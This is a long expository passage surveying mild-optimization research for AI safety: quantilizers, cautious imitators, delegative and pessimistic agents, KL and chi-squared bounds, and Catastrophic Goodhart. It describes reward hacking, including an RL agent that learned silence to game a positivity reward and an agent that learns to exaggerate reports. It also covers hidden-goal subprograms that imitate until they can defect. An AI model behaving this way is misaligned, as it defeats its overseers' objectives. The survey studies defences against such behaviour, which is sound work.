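In a toy example, the method does much better than its bounds guarantee. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. For these settings, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to explain this success. The setup also favored the method, since the true agent was among those models by construction.

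That last condition is the main assumption. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that it is infeasible in many real settings, because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly. They also can't offer general guidance on choosing α, which depends on the unknown *w*. Finally, they assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

Cohen presented the work in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The problem is that a learned model might contain a program with its own goals, which imitates faithfully until it has an opportunity to pursue them. To act on those goals, the program has to disagree with the correct model, and the disagreement triggers a request for help. Cohen claimed to bound what these programs could accomplish, but did not claim that eliminating them in practice would be easy. A critic in a later discussion thought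 the number of requests might depend on a ratio of prior weights as large as 2¹⁰⁰. The critic also expected efficient learning methods to run one model at a time, so consulting all the plausible ones could multiply the computation needed for each decision by that ratio.

### An imitator that has to guess

When an ordinary imitator is unsure, it spreads its probability over everything the person it imitates might do, instead of asking. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such an imitator and still behave in ways the person never would.

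An agent can be close to an imitator of a person without being close to the person. For example, a person may never press a certain button, while an imitator with limited data gives pressing it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is as close to it as possible, but its density ratio relative to the person is infinite because it sometimes presses the button.

The main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person and halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program.

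1. Take any model that fits the person's record, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Construct a variant that behaves identically until the event happens, and from then on follows a plan with a nearly maximal score.
3. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers the event, the utility function, a target score and a search for the plan. Its prior weight is therefore at least 1/2^Δ of the original's.
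4. The two have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of data has changed their relative weights.

When the event occurs, the imitator gives the high-scoring plan a probability of at least about 1/2^Δ, even if the person would never carry it out. If Δ were 20, that would be about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might then follow the plan one time in 10,000, and one with q at one in a million might follow it every time. Δ could be far larger than 20, since a program that searches for good plans takes some space. In that case the proof shows a danger only for agents allowed to deviate far from the imitator, not at moderate values of q.

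More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

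The theorem is about an uncomputable ideal and an agent clever enough to find the high-scoring plan, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in a real system. They used Mixtral, an open language model, to play a student, trained an agent to play the teacher, and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the agent's KL divergence (the average log density ratio) from plain Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. Ten nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000.

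The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and short turns fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence. GPT-3.5-turbo rated plain Mixtral the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

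Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this, and infer that the agent is further from the data than from the model. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because Mixtral was trained on a broad collection of text rather than a record of teachers, and such text can contain blank templates and broken pages. They also say that their results don't directly validate the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that the best-scoring plans are simple in general. It does make it hard to defend measuring c on people and then sampling from a model of them.

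The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator from the 2021 paper as the base. While the correct model remains plausible, the minimum probability that the plausible models give each action is no higher than the person's own. If a rule's density ratio relative to these minimums is below 1/q, its ratio relative to the person is too, and the original bound of c/q applies with c measured on the person. If the minimums add up to less than q, no full distribution satisfies the cap, and the system must ask for help or do nothing. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models in parallel might be a step toward one, but hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible.

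Two of the same researchers sound more optimistic in a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). They argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six arguments that they would, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator taking control. The two positions are compatible, because a harmful action with a tiny probability remains improbable when a system merely imitates, but becomes a problem when an optimizer searches for it. On this view, q = 1 can be safe with a learned γ for which a small q is not. The imitation must stay faithful over long periods and in new circumstances, which even an advocate of imitation as the easiest route to alignment calls nontrivial. The advocate argues that faithful imitation would solve alignment, and that any other solution more or less has to solve imitation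 implicitly, by modeling the person's preferences.

### Does the base have to be human?

One might conclude that mild optimization is safe only near human-like behaviour. Both parts of that phrase are misleading.

"Near" refers to likelihood, not resemblance. The silent teacher is near Mixtral in this sense, although it resembles no competent teacher. A robot that assembles a chair exactly as people do, but slightly faster than anyone ever has, is infinitely far from a record of human assembly, because that speed has zero probability under the record.

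The derivation of c/q uses only the average hidden cost of γ, so γ need not be human-like. It can describe software, a committee or a mixture of the two. Suppose human dispatchers find an excellent ambulance route 1% of the time, and a routing program with an equally good safety record finds one 20% of the time. A quantilizer that always finds one requires q = 0.01 with the dispatchers as its base and q = 0.2 with the program, so switching to the program lowers the cost bound from 100c to 5c. A base that outperforms people and is equally safe therefore lets a quantilizer achieve more under the same bound.

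The human track record also covers only what people do at human speed and with human powers. A new program has to build up its own record, and supporting a risk limit of one in a million per draw takes three million uneventful draws.

### Building a better base in steps

A quantilizer might help to produce a safe and superhuman γ. But quantilizing the result again with the same proxy gains nothing, because the fractions multiply, as they did for the model trained ten times on the better half of its outputs. After *n* rounds, the bound is c/q^*n*.

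Abram Demski proposed a more ambitious version in 2018 and revised it in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. His quantilizer selects whole question-answering systems. People supply the first base distribution over these systems and the first function for judging them. In each later round, the procedure draws two systems from the previous round's output, asks one for a judging function and the other for a safe base distribution, and quantilizes with their answers. Each generation is intended to interpret people's feedback more accurately, including feedback about how to reason. Later generations always depend on people's original feedback because it shapes the first round.

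Demski saw that the risk bound gets worse with every round, but did not work out how fast. A simple model gives a rough estimate. It assumes that a sound system always proposes a sound judging function and a base with a catastrophe probability of at most c, and that one bad system of the two is enough to spoil the next round. If *r* is the bound after one round, the bound after the next is 2*r* + c/q. The table uses c at one in a million and q = 0.01.

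| Round | Bound when quantilizing the same γ repeatedly | Bound in the simple model of Demski's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.07% |
| 10 | none | 10% |
| 14 | none | none |

New proposals make the bound grow much more slowly, but it still more than doubles each time. Demski tentatively suggested requiring every round to halve the chance of catastrophe. In this model that would not be enough, because the final system depends on two parents, four grandparents and so on, and the first generation's faults keep accumulating even if later rounds add none. The scheme works only if sound systems correct the faults they inherit. Demski hoped that a good enough start would lead to this, but could find nothing in the procedure that guarantees it.

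He also worried about what the first base contains. For every capable system with the intended values, there may be many equally coherent ones with other values. If one random system in a billion is the kind people want and ten in a billion are capable and hostile, c is ten times the probability of success, and no choice of q helps. Demski's answer was to sample small modifications of a working system instead of random systems. That requires a measure of distance under which near neighbours are safe, which is hard to find because a neighbour might differ only in preferring that its successor have the opposite values.

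The bound c/q is a worst case, and a quantilizer's actual expected harm may be no higher than that of γ. If its designers run it long enough to establish this, they can use it as a new base whose c comes from observation, which removes the first round's factor of 1/q. Repeated quantilizing alone can't remove that factor. One commenter on Demski's post favoured a similarly gradual approach, in which a system follows a safe policy except in a list of approved situations, and people extend the list over time. Both methods require that any failures along the way be small enough to survive.

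### When the reference policy is weak

A cap on the density ratio limits success as well as harm, so a constrained learner with a weak base can achieve only limited success, however accurate its proxy. Researchers who train agents outside language modelling often have only a weak base, such as a few hand-written rules.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that penalizing divergence from a reference policy can produce good language models despite a flawed reward, if the reference performs well enough. They look for another method for settings where no such reference exists. One of their examples is a traffic controller that maximizes average speed by having cars block the on-ramps to a highway.

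The method uses the weak reference policy for comparison and doesn't require the learner to stay near it. An agent optimizes the proxy, and people compare its behaviour with the reference policy's. The method then learns a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering the scores of behaviour that people disliked but the proxy had ranked higher, and the cycle repeats. On a set of benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, it matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch.

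These results are indirect evidence about the ceiling, since they show how useful a weak policy can be to a learner that can depart from it. However, the learner loses the cost bound. A quantilizer limits the harm from unnoticed errors, whereas this learner optimizes fully against any error the comparisons have not yet exposed.

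## Decisions made many times

The bound c/q covers one decision, but a system that trades shares or runs a factory makes thousands, and each one changes the situation for the next. If the system quantilizes every decision separately, the factor in its cost bound can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The system can keep the factor at 1/q by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but it then loses most of its performance.

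### How small deviations multiply

Suppose a trader buys or sells one unit each day, with equal probability, and closes the position after 100 days. The firm fails if the position reaches 100 units, which happens only if the trader buys every day. The probability of that is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. The proxy utility is the size of the final position.

A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that treats each day as a separate decision always adds a unit. On any one day this is twice as likely as under γ. Over 100 days the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, and the firm is certain to fail. In general, if each of *n* decisions has a density ratio of up to 1/q, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach (1/q)^*n*. Chance events don't affect this ratio, because given what has happened so far, their probabilities are the same whoever is acting.

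The system could instead draw complete 100-day sequences from γ, rank them by final position and pick one from the top half. No sequence is then more than twice as likely as it was under γ, but the average final position is only about 8 units.

| Rule | Average final position | Largest density ratio for a whole sequence | Probability that the firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the trader | 0 | 1 | 8 in 10³¹ |
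| Quantilize each day, q = 0.993 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 in 10³⁰ |
| Quantilize complete sequences, q = 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 in 10³⁰ |
| Quantilize each day, q = 0.5 | 100 | 10³⁰ | 1 |

A system that decides day by day can keep the overall ratio at 2 only by discarding less than 1% of γ each day, which gains it almost nothing. Selecting complete sequences gains much more under the same limit on the ratio, but the gain grows only with the square root of the number of days. Over 10,000 days it would be about 80 units, less than a hundredth of a unit per day, so the system would behave almost exactly like the trader on any given day.

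The computation required doesn't prevent the dangerous outcome either. A system would need about 10³⁰ draws to find the sequence that ruins the firm if it drew complete sequences, but only about 200, or two a day, if it decided day by day.

### When costs add up independently

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games", in which a system repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. In the trader example, quantilizing each round can be ruinous, while quantilizing over all the rounds at once achieves little. Taylor also considered a special case that avoids both problems, in which the rounds are independent and both utility and hidden cost add up across them.

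Suppose the firm can't fail, and the only hidden cost is a $1 fee on each unit bought. The trader pays $50 on average over 100 days. The quantilizer that decides each day with q = 0.5 pays $100, twice as much, even though it is 10³⁰ times as likely as γ to produce that sequence of purchases. The single-decision theorem limits its expected cost each day to 1/q times the trader's, so its expected total is also at most 1/q times the trader's, however many days there are. The quantilizer keeps the full gain of 100 units.

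This works because the fee on one day doesn't depend on what the system did on other days. If each harm instead depends on a combination of up to *k* decisions, the factor for independent rounds can be as high as (1/q)^*k*. With q = 0.5, a harm that takes three decisions can become eight times as likely. The firm's failure takes 100 decisions, so the factor can be as high as 2^100 and the bound is useless. The bank in the earlier example had the same problem, with many customers instead of many days.

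Designers who quantilize each decision separately therefore need to know how harms combine over time, which they can't work out from the average hidden harm of a single decision.

### Capping how often the system visits each state

In most tasks, each decision changes the situation in which later ones are made. A finite Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task. It has finitely many states and actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Each state has a reward, and a discount makes later rewards count for less.

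Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, adapts quantilization to this setting. The hidden cost is a penalty on states, never negative, which the agent can't see. The designers trust a reference policy σ, which takes the place of the base distribution. Let Z_σ(*s*) be the share of its time that σ spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less, and let Z_π(*s*) be the same share for a policy π. If σ's average penalty is at most η, the "quantilal" policy is the π that maximizes

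average reward − η × (largest value of Z_π(*s*)/Z_σ(*s*) over all states).

The subtracted term is the worst case, where the whole penalty falls on the state with the largest ratio. The expression has the same form as the quantilizer's guaranteed value (expected proxy utility minus c/q), with η in place of c. But the cap now applies to visits to states, so it already accounts for how a series of actions can lead the agent to states the reference policy rarely visits.

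Kosoy finds the policy with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently:

1. Assign each pair of a state and an action a share of the agent's time, so that the shares add up to 1.
2. Require the time spent in each state to match the rate at which the agent starts in it or arrives from other states.
3. Allow no time in states that the reference policy never visits.
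4. Among the assignments that remain, find the one that maximizes the expression above.
5. In each state, choose actions at random in proportion to their shares.

The computing time grows polynomially rather than exponentially as the designers add states and actions. Ordinary planning in these environments also takes polynomial time, so the safety term doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder.

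### An example with three states

In this example, a boiler's pressure can be normal, high or very high. At every step the operator can raise the pressure by one level or reset it to normal, and raising it at the top level keeps it there. The rewards for the three levels are 0, 1 and 3. The human operator raises the pressure 10% of the time, whatever the level, and otherwise resets it, so the pressure is normal 90% of the time, high 9% and very high 1%. We assume that the average penalty under this behaviour is at most η = 0.05, and that the future counts nearly as much as the present, so only long-run shares of time matter.

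| Policy | Time at normal, high and very high pressure | Average reward | Largest visit ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the operator | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.12 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.6 | 83%, 14%, 3% | 0.22 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Quantilal policy | 47%, 47%, 5% | 0.63 | 5.3 | 0.37 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.1 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3 | 100 | −2 |

Here the step-by-step quantilizers rank raising the pressure above resetting it. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer always raises it. Each action is then at most ten times as likely as under the operator, but the boiler spends 100 times as long at very high pressure. With ten levels above normal instead of two, it would spend 10¹⁰ times as long at the top level. Setting q = 0.6 gives the best guarantee of any step-by-step quantilizer here, but that guarantee is barely better than imitation's.

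The quantilal policy does much better because it raises the pressure freely only where doing so adds little risk. From normal, it always raises the pressure. This makes it ten times as likely as the operator to do so, which is safe under the assumptions because the operator already spends a fair amount of time at high pressure. From high, it raises the pressure one time in nine and otherwise resets it, because the operator seldom visits the next level. From very high, it always resets the pressure.

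The guarantee depends on what the designers count as a state. Under the quantilal policy the pressure mostly alternates between normal and high, hour after hour, which the operator would practically never do. If the metal weakens with every change of pressure, the harm depends on the history, and a penalty on the current pressure level can't represent it. The designers could add accumulated wear to each state. The policy would then avoid levels of wear that the operator rarely reaches, but the number of states would grow, and the designers would need to know how often the operator reaches each one. For tasks with long histories the number of states can be so large that even a polynomial-time algorithm takes too long to run.

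### Learning from an advisor without falling into traps

A quantilal policy also requires an accurate model of how the environment works. An agent that has to learn this by experience may make a mistake it can't undo.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while a single use of action *b* reduces all future rewards to 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking all future reward. The usual theorems about reinforcement learning assume that such traps don't exist, as the theorem for the threshold rule did, or treat falling into them during training as acceptable. Neither approach is much use for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery.

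Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The theorem assumes that the environment is a finite Markov decision process, that the agent sees the true reward, and that one of a finite list of hypotheses correctly describes both the environment and the advisor. The advisor must also be "ε-sane", which imposes two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run.
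- The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses that become sufficiently improbable. Before each action, it checks whether all the remaining hypotheses agree that the advisor might take that action in the current state. If they don't, it delegates to the advisor.

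The result is near-optimal performance. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy, counted here from the first step. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows in proportion to that root. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the bound is a tenth as large and the agent needs about ten times as many delegations.

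The advisor doesn't have to perform well. Suppose one of 100 slot machines always pays and the others never do. Someone who picks machines at random is a sane advisor for any ε below 1%, because no machine does lasting damage. This advisor wins 1% of the time, as would an agent that always delegated, but Kosoy's agent eventually wins nearly every time. But if the advisor's chance of taking an optimal action falls by a factor of 1,000, the regret bound rises roughly sixfold and the bound on delegations about 180-fold, as long as the horizon is long enough for the theorem to apply.

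The condition on traps is much harder to satisfy. An advisor who blunders into a trap once in a million decisions doesn't count as sane, and the agent could come to regard the blunder as a safe action and repeat it. An earlier version of the result, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), also allows for states in which the reward signal and the advisor become unreliable, provided the advisor never leads the agent into them. Kosoy called the requirement unrealistic for humans and noted that it rules out the application of most interest, using AI to prevent catastrophes, since an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need that help.

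Michael Cohen commented on the 2017 post that the result seemed to apply only to environments without traps, because one step of the proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start. This objection appears to be mistaken, because the step removes states that the agent can never enter, and a trap is a state that it can enter but never leave. Cohen's later work with Hutter describes Kosoy's theorem as allowing for traps.

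### An agent that assumes the worst

The later paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), assumes far less about the environment. What happens next may depend on the entire history, and there may be infinitely many candidate models, as long as one of them is correct. The agent can consult a mentor, who need not be skilled or safe. The performance theorem requires only that the mentor's policy is also on a list of candidates. The remaining, technical assumption is that the rewards the agent actually observes never fall below some positive minimum.

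At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds β, which might be 95%.
2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of these models. This worst-case reward is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
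4. If the mentor would beat the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. The value guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's near-optimal result because it leaves open whether the agent ever does better than the mentor. It also compares the two policies from the agent's current situation, so it would still hold if the agent had fallen into a trap from which the mentor would do badly too. The theorem sets no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the mentor's level.

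Protection from traps comes from a separate theorem about precedent. For any event that has never happened and that a program with limited resources could recognize, the agent will probably never be the one to make it happen if β is close enough to 1. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it.

The proof uses the same kind of variant model as the previous section's argument against learned imitators. This one matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, so no observation before the event can count against it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps this model under consideration and therefore assigns a pessimistic value of zero to any plan that causes the event. It then picks another plan or calls the mentor. The variant is protective here because the agent plans for the worst, unlike in the imitator's case, where an optimizer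 could exploit it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of the variant model. If that weight is one in 100,000, the designers need β = 99.99999% to guarantee a probability of at most 1%. Letting the mentor act alone at first helps, because the agent's beliefs then concentrate on the truth. Even so, the agent is a theoretical ideal that nobody can compute except for very simple classes of models.

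### Ordinary steps and extraordinary sequences

An agent that takes only actions its mentor might take can still outperform the mentor over many decisions. Cohen and Hutter asked whether their agent would become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approached 1, and found a simple counterexample. A mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. With β close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor wouldn't, but this rules out neither heads nor tails. At every setting of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so a statistical test will eventually distinguish it from the mentor.

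A sequence of ordinary steps can far exceed the advisor's performance. With the 100 slot machines, a run of 1,000 correct choices has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ under the random advisor. An agent that has learned which machine pays routinely produces such runs and does no harm. A huge density ratio for a whole sequence only means that the designers can't use the average harm of the advisor's behaviour to show that the sequence is safe. They can still show this if they know that every step is safe regardless of what came before.

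The trader example shows how much that knowledge has to cover. Adding a unit is harmless on most days, but on the last day, with a position of 99 units, it destroys the firm, and the trader would still do it half the time. The trader is therefore not a sane advisor, although a trader working alone would practically never reach that position. An agent can bring about situations that the advisor has never faced, and Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor to be safe in those too.

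The precedent theorem has a related gap, because it doesn't cover actions that the mentor selects. In the coin example, an observer is sure to become 99% certain at some point that the coin is biased. A sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never makes the toss that first brings the observer to 99%, so the mentor nearly always makes it. But the agent can presumably bring the record of tosses close enough to 99% that an ordinary toss by the mentor reaches it. Once an event has a precedent, the theorem no longer stops the agent from repeating it. Designers who trust a mentor never to cause a catastrophe therefore have to trust the mentor's judgement in situations the agent has created.

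Both theorems about consulting also measure performance by the reward that the agent observes. If that reward is a flawed proxy, near-optimal performance may mean exploiting the flaw. Suppose an advisor who writes reports exaggerates in 5% of them, and the proxy favours exaggeration. Exaggerating isn't a trap, so Kosoy's agent can learn to do it in every report, 20 times as often as the advisor. Once the agent has identified the true hypothesis, it is at most 1/ε times as likely as the advisor to take any given action. In independent rounds whose harms add up, it therefore has the same kind of bound as a quantilizer with q = ε. Where its choices affect later states, the ratios can multiply again.

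How much capability must be given up for safety depends on what the designers know about the advisor. If they know that its steps are safe in every state, performance can approach the optimum with no corresponding loss of safety. If they know only that its behaviour has a low average cost, they have to cap how far the whole course of events departs from what the advisor would produce, which limits performance. In 2018 Kosoy planned to combine the two approaches by replacing the sane advisor with one who occasionally falls into traps. The agent would then compete with the best quantilal policy instead of the best possible one, and its regret bound would include a term proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps.

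## Limits on average divergence: KL penalties, chi-squared penalties and best-of-n

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single action can become, but developers of language models usually limit an average instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model's score is the proxy utility, and the language model before this training, called the reference model, is γ. A penalty discourages the trained policy from departing from γ. This penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence, which averages the log density ratio over the trained policy's own answers.

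Developers can estimate this average from a sample of answers, but not the largest density ratio, which may belong to an answer that never appears in the sample. The average can also be low even when the ratio on a rare answer is enormous.

### What a KL limit guarantees

Suppose an event has probability ε under γ and probability p under the trained policy. Someone who learns only whether the event happened has less information than someone who sees the whole answer, and discarding information never increases KL divergence. Therefore

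KL ≥ p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

The terms p ln p and (1 − p) ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term containing ln(1 − ε) only makes the right side larger. Dropping it and rearranging gives

p ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

If ε is one in a million and the KL divergence is 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), the event can have a probability of up to about 0.19. If the *largest* log density ratio were capped at 2 nats instead, every answer would be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so the event's probability would be at most about 7 in a million.

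Better mathematics can't close this gap, because a policy can imitate γ 82% of the time and cause the event the other 18% with a KL divergence of only 2 nats. The event is then about 180,000 times as likely as under γ, a log ratio of 12. But the policy causes it only 18% of the time, so it contributes 2.2 nats to the average, and the slightly lower probability of everything else lowers the total to 2. In the earlier example of the trader, a policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats over the 100 days could ruin the firm 3% of the time, although the trader would do so only 8 times in 10³¹.

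A KL limit therefore gives no bound on expected hidden cost if all the designers know is that the average under γ is at most c. The whole cost might fall on an event of probability ε, with size c/ε. As ε shrinks, the probability that the policy can give the event falls only as 1/ln(1/ε), while the cost grows as 1/ε. The designers need a second assumption, such as a maximum cost B for any single action. The expected cost is then at most

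B(KL + ln 2)/ln(B/c).

With c = 1, B = 1,000,000 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, this bound is about 195,000, whereas capping the density ratio at e² gives a bound of 7.4 without any assumption about B.

### What a chi-squared limit guarantees

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the density ratio under γ. Since the density ratio averages 1 under γ, the policy's expected hidden cost exceeds γ's by exactly the covariance between the density ratio and the hidden cost. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

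expected cost ≤ c + √(χ² × Var C),

where Var C is the variance of the hidden cost under γ.

A policy whose density ratio never exceeds *r* has a χ² divergence of at most *r* − 1 and a KL divergence of at most ln *r*. For *r* = e², the table shows how probable a policy can make a rare event under each limit.

| Limit on the policy | Event with probability 1 in 1,000 under γ | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
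|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 7.4 | 0.74% | 7.4 in a million | 7.4 in a trillion |
| χ² at most 6.4 | 8.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 in a million |
| KL at most 2 nats | 39% | 18% | 8.3% |

The chi-squared limit is much stronger than the KL limit for very rare events, but it still allows an event's probability to grow from ε to roughly √ε.

The bound also requires the designers to know the variance of the hidden cost, which is harder to establish than the average because it depends mostly on rare, enormous harms. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 has a hidden cost of 1,000, so the average cost is 1 and the variance is 999. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² of 9, so the chi-squared bound is about 96, far above the 10 that follows from its density ratio. If the standard deviation is only 1 and the average is still 1, the chi-squared bound falls to 4, which is tighter than the density-ratio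 bound.

### How heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy utility as the true value plus an error. It proves that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under γ, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score *t* decays more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows, as it does for the Pareto distribution.

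The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a very high score *t*.
2. Raise the total probability of answers that score above *t* to *k*/*t*, where *k* is a fixed number.
3. Reduce the probability of all other answers in proportion.

The average score rises by about *k* or more, because answers worth at least *t* now have probability *k*/*t*. The KL divergence is at most about *k*/*t* times log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of those answers under γ. With a heavy tail, log(1/*p*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* increases.

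For example, suppose scores follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and an average of 2. Under γ, an answer has a one in a trillion chance of scoring above a million. A policy that raises this chance to one in 10,000 has an average score of about 202, with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats. A policy that instead gives answers scoring above a billion a probability of one in 10 million has the same average score, with a KL divergence of 0.0000024 nats.

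If the true value is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can't raise its average by much. For a normally distributed true value, the average can rise by at most √(2 KL) standard deviations, which is 0.06 for a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats. So the policy appears to be a hundred times better than the reference model but is worth about the same. "Catastrophic Goodhart" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the theorem is about the lack of improvement in true value. The policy behaves like the reference model in 9,999 answers out of 10,000, and whether the remaining answer is harmful or merely worthless depends on the application.

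Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase the score and the divergence together. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making a rare exploit more extreme, and stay at the target by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

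### Why the quantilizer's bound survives

The first policy in the Pareto example makes some answers 100 million times as likely as under γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make any answer at most 100 times as likely, so its cost bound holds for any shape of tail.

But the bound doesn't guarantee that quantilizing does any better than sampling from γ. Another theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* covers the satisficer that draws actions from γ until one reaches its threshold, which makes it a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted actions falls back to γ's average as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly every action that reaches a very high threshold does so through a huge error.

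Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Independently of true value, 1% of actions have an error that follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, and the rest have none. The average error is then 0.02.

| Score required | Fraction accepted, q | Average true value | Average error | Bound on error, c/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.31% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
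| 4 | 0.08% | 0.8 | 6.4 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 20 | 190 |

The bound holds in every row, and the proxy score keeps rising as q shrinks. But the quantilizer that accepts one action in 10,000 is hardly better than imitation, and far worse than the one that accepts one in 40. Heavy-tailed errors limit how small a useful q can be, even when their only harm is to make the selection ineffective.

### When light tails are enough

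Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

The policy that maximizes expected score minus β times the KL divergence from γ multiplies each answer's probability under γ by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the score. Since U is the true value plus the error, this factor splits into one part that depends only on the true value and another that depends only on the error. If the true value and the error are independent under γ, the policy selects for true value exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy. It also selects for error, which inflates the score without making good answers less likely.

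A weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every level of true value, isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with standard deviation 1, the proxy is exact for values beyond ±1, and mediocre actions between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4. At a high enough threshold, almost every accepted action is a mediocre one with a lucky error. (They say that the average true value then tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the better of the mediocre actions clear the threshold more easily, but it still stops growing.)

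To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, they examined two open ones. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores for random token strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling 7B's scores for text from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling scores unusually highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, and its KL divergence from the chat model would be about 13 nats because the chat model almost never writes that string.

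The search couldn't cover every string, but it suggests that these reward models don't give the enormous scores at a small KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires. Yet other researchers had already seen true quality decline under heavy optimization, which couldn't happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, so that the features which inflate a score also make the answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

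### Best-of-n as a soft quantilizer

Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers from γ and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the *n* draws, which happens with probability at most *n* times the answer's probability under γ. So the density ratio is at most *n*, and the expected hidden cost is at most *nc*, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

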